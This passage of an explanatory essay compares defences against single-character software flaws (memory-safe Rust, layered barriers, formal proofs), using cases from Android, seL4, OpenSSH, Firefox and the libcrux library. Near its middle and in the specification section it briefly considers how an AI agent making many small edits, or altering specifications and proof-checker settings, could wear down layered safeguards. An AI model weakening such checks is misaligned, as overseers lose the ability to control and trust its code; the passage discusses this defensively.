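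OpenTitan's software also makes important checks twice, once by testing the condition and once by testing its opposite, so skipping one instruction isn't enough to bypass them. A compiler will often delete the second check because it looks redundant. The developers therefore pass values through a function that hides them from the compiler, but they warn that it "makes no guarantees" and that somebody still has to inspect the final instructions. The extra checks make the program larger, so the developers include a setting that returns to single checks.

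### Languages in which a stray byte does less

Several of the flaws described so far depended on reading or writing outside a buffer, which C allows but memory-safe languages do not. If a Rust program tries to access position 12 in a buffer whose positions run from 0 to 11, it stops with an error before it touches the memory past the end. Programmers can write "<=" for "<" in Rust as easily as in C, but the usual result is a crash. Rust's compiler also rejects ordinary code that might use memory after freeing it.

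In a memory-safe language such as Rust, fewer of the possible one-character changes would make a program exploitable, but one may still be enough. A reversed password check, for example, is just as dangerous in Rust. Some stricter rules also prevent errors unrelated to memory. Rust does not accept an assignment as a condition, so the "=" that somebody planted in Linux in 2003 would not have compiled.

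Google counted one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Android's C and C++ code historically had about 1,000 per million lines.

This rate is based on only one flaw, but even if there were five more undiscovered ones, it would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than for C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have had many more years to find flaws in code written in the older languages. That probably explains some of the gap, though it would be surprising if it explained most of it. The figures also count flaws in finished code, so they don't directly measure what share of small changes would create a flaw.

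In 2025, memory-safety flaws made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. That is a success for Google's approach, but more than 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities were of kinds that memory safety does not prevent.

The single Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", a label Rust requires for operations its compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is unsafe. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much code would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws.

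Vander Stoep isn't sure why unsafe Rust has done so much better, but suggests the extra attention it gets from reviewers is one reason. The `unsafe` keyword should also help against hostile authors, because anyone who wants to plant a memory flaw in Rust normally has to work in or around unsafe code, and a simple tool can list every place the keyword appears.

Vander Stoep reports that Rust saved work as well as improving security. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Developers also rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These figures come from Google, which had already trained people in Rust and was using it mainly for new code. Rewriting millions of lines of working C would take far more work than using Rust for new code, and could introduce new mistakes.

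### Several flaws at once

Even if the CrabbyAVIF overflow had reached the public, it would have been useless to an attacker on many phones. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, puts guard pages around large blocks of memory. A program crashes when it touches a guard page, so the overflow would have crashed the program before reaching anything valuable. Vander Stoep notes that some manufacturers don't use Scudo on their devices, and Google is trying to make it mandatory.

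An attacker facing a second barrier like this needs a second flaw. Anyone exploiting the "&" in Firefox would probably have needed one too, to escape the browser sandbox.

Barriers and memory-safe languages also reinforce each other. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each layer contains ten suitable flaws. The attacker has 1,000 combinations to choose from. If developers reduce each layer to one flaw, only one combination is left, so a tenfold improvement in each layer reduces the attacker's options a thousandfold. (These numbers are invented, and real flaws don't always combine so freely.)

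Layers also make a limit on edit size more useful. If every attack on a program requires edits to two separate layers, an author who can make only one small edit cannot create a working attack. But an AI agent that makes hundreds of small changes could eventually weaken both layers. The protection is much stronger if no single author, human or AI, can edit both.

Layering defenses also fails if one layer already has a hole. In Froxlor, the filter on root commands already let "|" through, so disabling the email format check was enough to create an exploitable vulnerability. Nobody could have seen from the faulty line that the email check was the only barrier left.

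A small change can disable a barrier itself. The stray full stop in xz removed a sandbox, and the program worked normally without it. A barrier can also expose code that attackers could not otherwise reach, as user namespaces did with the faulty firewall code in Linux. The patch for that flaw, *netfilter* (Fasano and Westphal, 2026), describes it as exploitable on distributions that enable both user namespaces and nf_tables. Disabling either feature would have closed that route, but would also have broken software that relies on that feature.

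Vander Stoep, whose company uses many such layers, writes that they slowed software considerably, took a lot of programmers' time and still gave "insufficient assurance". He still wants to keep them, and the CrabbyAVIF case supports doing so.

### What a proof rules out

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a program behaves correctly on all inputs, whereas testing covers only some of them. People write a specification in a mathematical language and a proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks each step of the proof. If the checking is sound, a program that violates the specification cannot pass, however small or well disguised the violation is. An author can still choose any program that meets the specification.

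A well-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The seL4 project explains that its proofs rule out whole classes of mistakes, including buffer overflows and null-pointer errors. On some processors, they cover the compiled binary as well as the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the things that the proofs take for granted, including these:

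- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct. (This is the figure for ARM processors.)
- About 1,200 lines of code start the kernel correctly.
- The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts, and no cosmic ray changes its memory.
- Devices that can write to memory directly do not overwrite the kernel.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own access to memory to work normally.

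A wrong character in the assembly or start-up code could therefore create a vulnerability without making any proof fail. But reviewers can use the list to decide where to look, and carefully checking 1,540 lines is much easier than checking a whole kernel.

seL4's proof that secrets stay secret does not cover timing. An attacker may be able to learn something about a password or key by measuring how long a computer takes to process it. Two programs can give identical answers to every input and leak different amounts through their timing. If the specification doesn't mention timing, a hostile author can choose the leakier one. Accepting only the alphabetically first program with a valid proof would take away that choice, but the first program might leak too.

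Proofs take a lot of work. In May 2026, Apple released proofs for its versions of two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps, and Apple says formal verification in general requires "a tremendous investment of time and deep expertise". Apple still has to assume that its compiler works correctly, and it tested separately for leaks of secret information.

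Apple reports that its work on proving the code correct uncovered a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code. In rare cases, the omission could have produced wrong results, and the company says its existing tests would not have caught it.

### A "2" for a "1" in verified software

Recent mistakes in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, show how a small flaw can survive in software that people consider verified. Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had earlier helped create HACL*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source to generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect that code to the rest of a system. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Users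 found bugs in the unverified C more often, although it was only about 1 per cent of the code.

In libcrux, the unverified share is larger. *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) is one of a series of critical reports on the library by Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code. (It calls Cryspen "CE Labs".) The report describes a one-character mistake in Cryspen's version of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A signature includes a list of numbers, and with the smallest set of parameters, a program that verifies it must reject the signature unless every number is below 130,994 in absolute value. A programmer wrote "2" where the formula needed "1", which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything.

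The mistake lasted from January 2025 to March 2026. Honest signers don't produce numbers above the real limit, so ordinary use did not reveal it. Rust's memory safety didn't help because the wrong number never caused an out-of-bounds memory access. The proofs didn't help either, because Cryspen had not proved the main signature verification code correct.

It is doubtful that the flaw was of much use to an attacker. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms that the library accepted signatures it should have rejected. But only numbers from 130,994 to 131,072 wrongly passed, and Symbolic Software did not show that anyone could use them to forge another person's signature. It warned of a narrower danger, that a dishonest signer could make a signature that libcrux accepts and other programs reject.

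Other unverified parts of libcrux had mistakes with more obvious effects. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes a substitute function, used on ARM processors that lack a certain instruction, that passed on the wrong values and caused the library to produce incorrect secret keys and invalid signatures. Bhargavan, who had introduced the bug, explained that the newer machines he tested on never ran that code. In May 2026, RustSec (2026), a database of flaws in Rust software, added an entry for a mistake in hand-written assembly that compared 32 bits when only eight were meaningful. seL4's developers have to assume that their own assembly code contains no such mistake.

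### When the specification is wrong

Symbolic Software also found mistakes in the specifications and proofs. One definition multiplied x by itself instead of by y, again a difference of one character. The proof checker did not detect the error because it did not check the contents of the definition. It relied on statements about multiplication that the developers had configured it to accept without proof.

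Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes a proof containing the claim that certain numbers fit in one bit, when they need 12. A computer should reject that immediately. But the proofs for this part of the library were slow to check, and the default settings accepted slow proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the project that used the stricter setting. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed this part as fully verified.

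Bhargavan had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software presented its findings as a refutation, but the two sides were partly talking about different things. In each of these cases, the running code was correct, and the error was only in the mathematics meant to guarantee its correctness. Still, it is misleading to call code "verified" when nobody has checked its proof.

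*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) collects thirteen flaws from Symbolic Software's work on Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented their limits and checked their proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software and his criticism is severe, though Cryspen fixed the ML-DSA mistakes and credited their discoverer.

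A wrong specification makes a program exploitable only if the code also contains a mistake that the specification fails to rule out. An attacker therefore needs two small changes, one to the specification and one to the code, unless the specification is already wrong or incomplete. Developers who rely on proofs to restrain an AI agent shouldn't let that agent change the specification, or the settings that control which proofs the computer checks, without a separate review.

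### Which mistakes each defence would have stopped

The table applies these defences to the small mistakes described earlier and the one in libcrux. Its entries are partly guesswork, because nobody has rebuilt the programs to check them.

| Mistake | Widely spaced values | Memory-safe language | Second barrier | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in sudo's password result | Yes | No | Perhaps, with a repeated check | No |
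| OpenSSH, ">" for ">=" | No | Yes, leaving a crash | Only if the server had already given up root | Yes |
| Linux, an extra "!" | No | Perhaps | Yes, where users could not reach the code | Yes, if it covered the counts |
| Firefox, "&" for "\|" | No | Probably not | Partly, through the sandbox | Yes, if it covered the garbage collector |
| Firefox, bytes for elements | No | Yes, leaving a crash | Partly, through the sandbox | Yes |
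| Froxlor, "==" for "=" | No | No | It had one, with a hole | Yes, if the specification required a valid address |
| libcrux, "2" for "1" | No | No | Perhaps, with a second verifier | Yes, if it covered that code |

The Linux mistake is the hardest to judge. Rust would compile the wrong "!", and the reference count would still be wrong. But Rust programs can leave reference counting to the standard library, which keeps an object in memory as long as anything properly refers to it. With that design, the mistake might have damaged the firewall's rules without giving anybody root. If the developers had kept their own count and freed the memory in unsafe code, the vulnerability could have existed in Rust too.

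Rust would probably not have prevented the mistaken "&" in Firefox, because a garbage collector has to move data and change raw addresses, which requires unsafe code in Rust. Memory safety did not prevent the Froxlor vulnerability either, since its developers were already using PHP, a memory-safe language.

The column for proofs looks best, but it is also the most hypothetical. seL4 and the cryptographic libraries are small, and nobody has verified a program as large as Linux or Firefox. A partial proof could still be useful. Trying to prove that OpenSSH never reads outside its table of channels would have exposed the missing "=", even if nobody had specified anything else about the program. For Froxlor, somebody would have had to specify that the panel's email address must always be valid. The developers clearly wanted that, since they had written a check for it, but a general proof of memory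 safety would not have revealed that the check did nothing.
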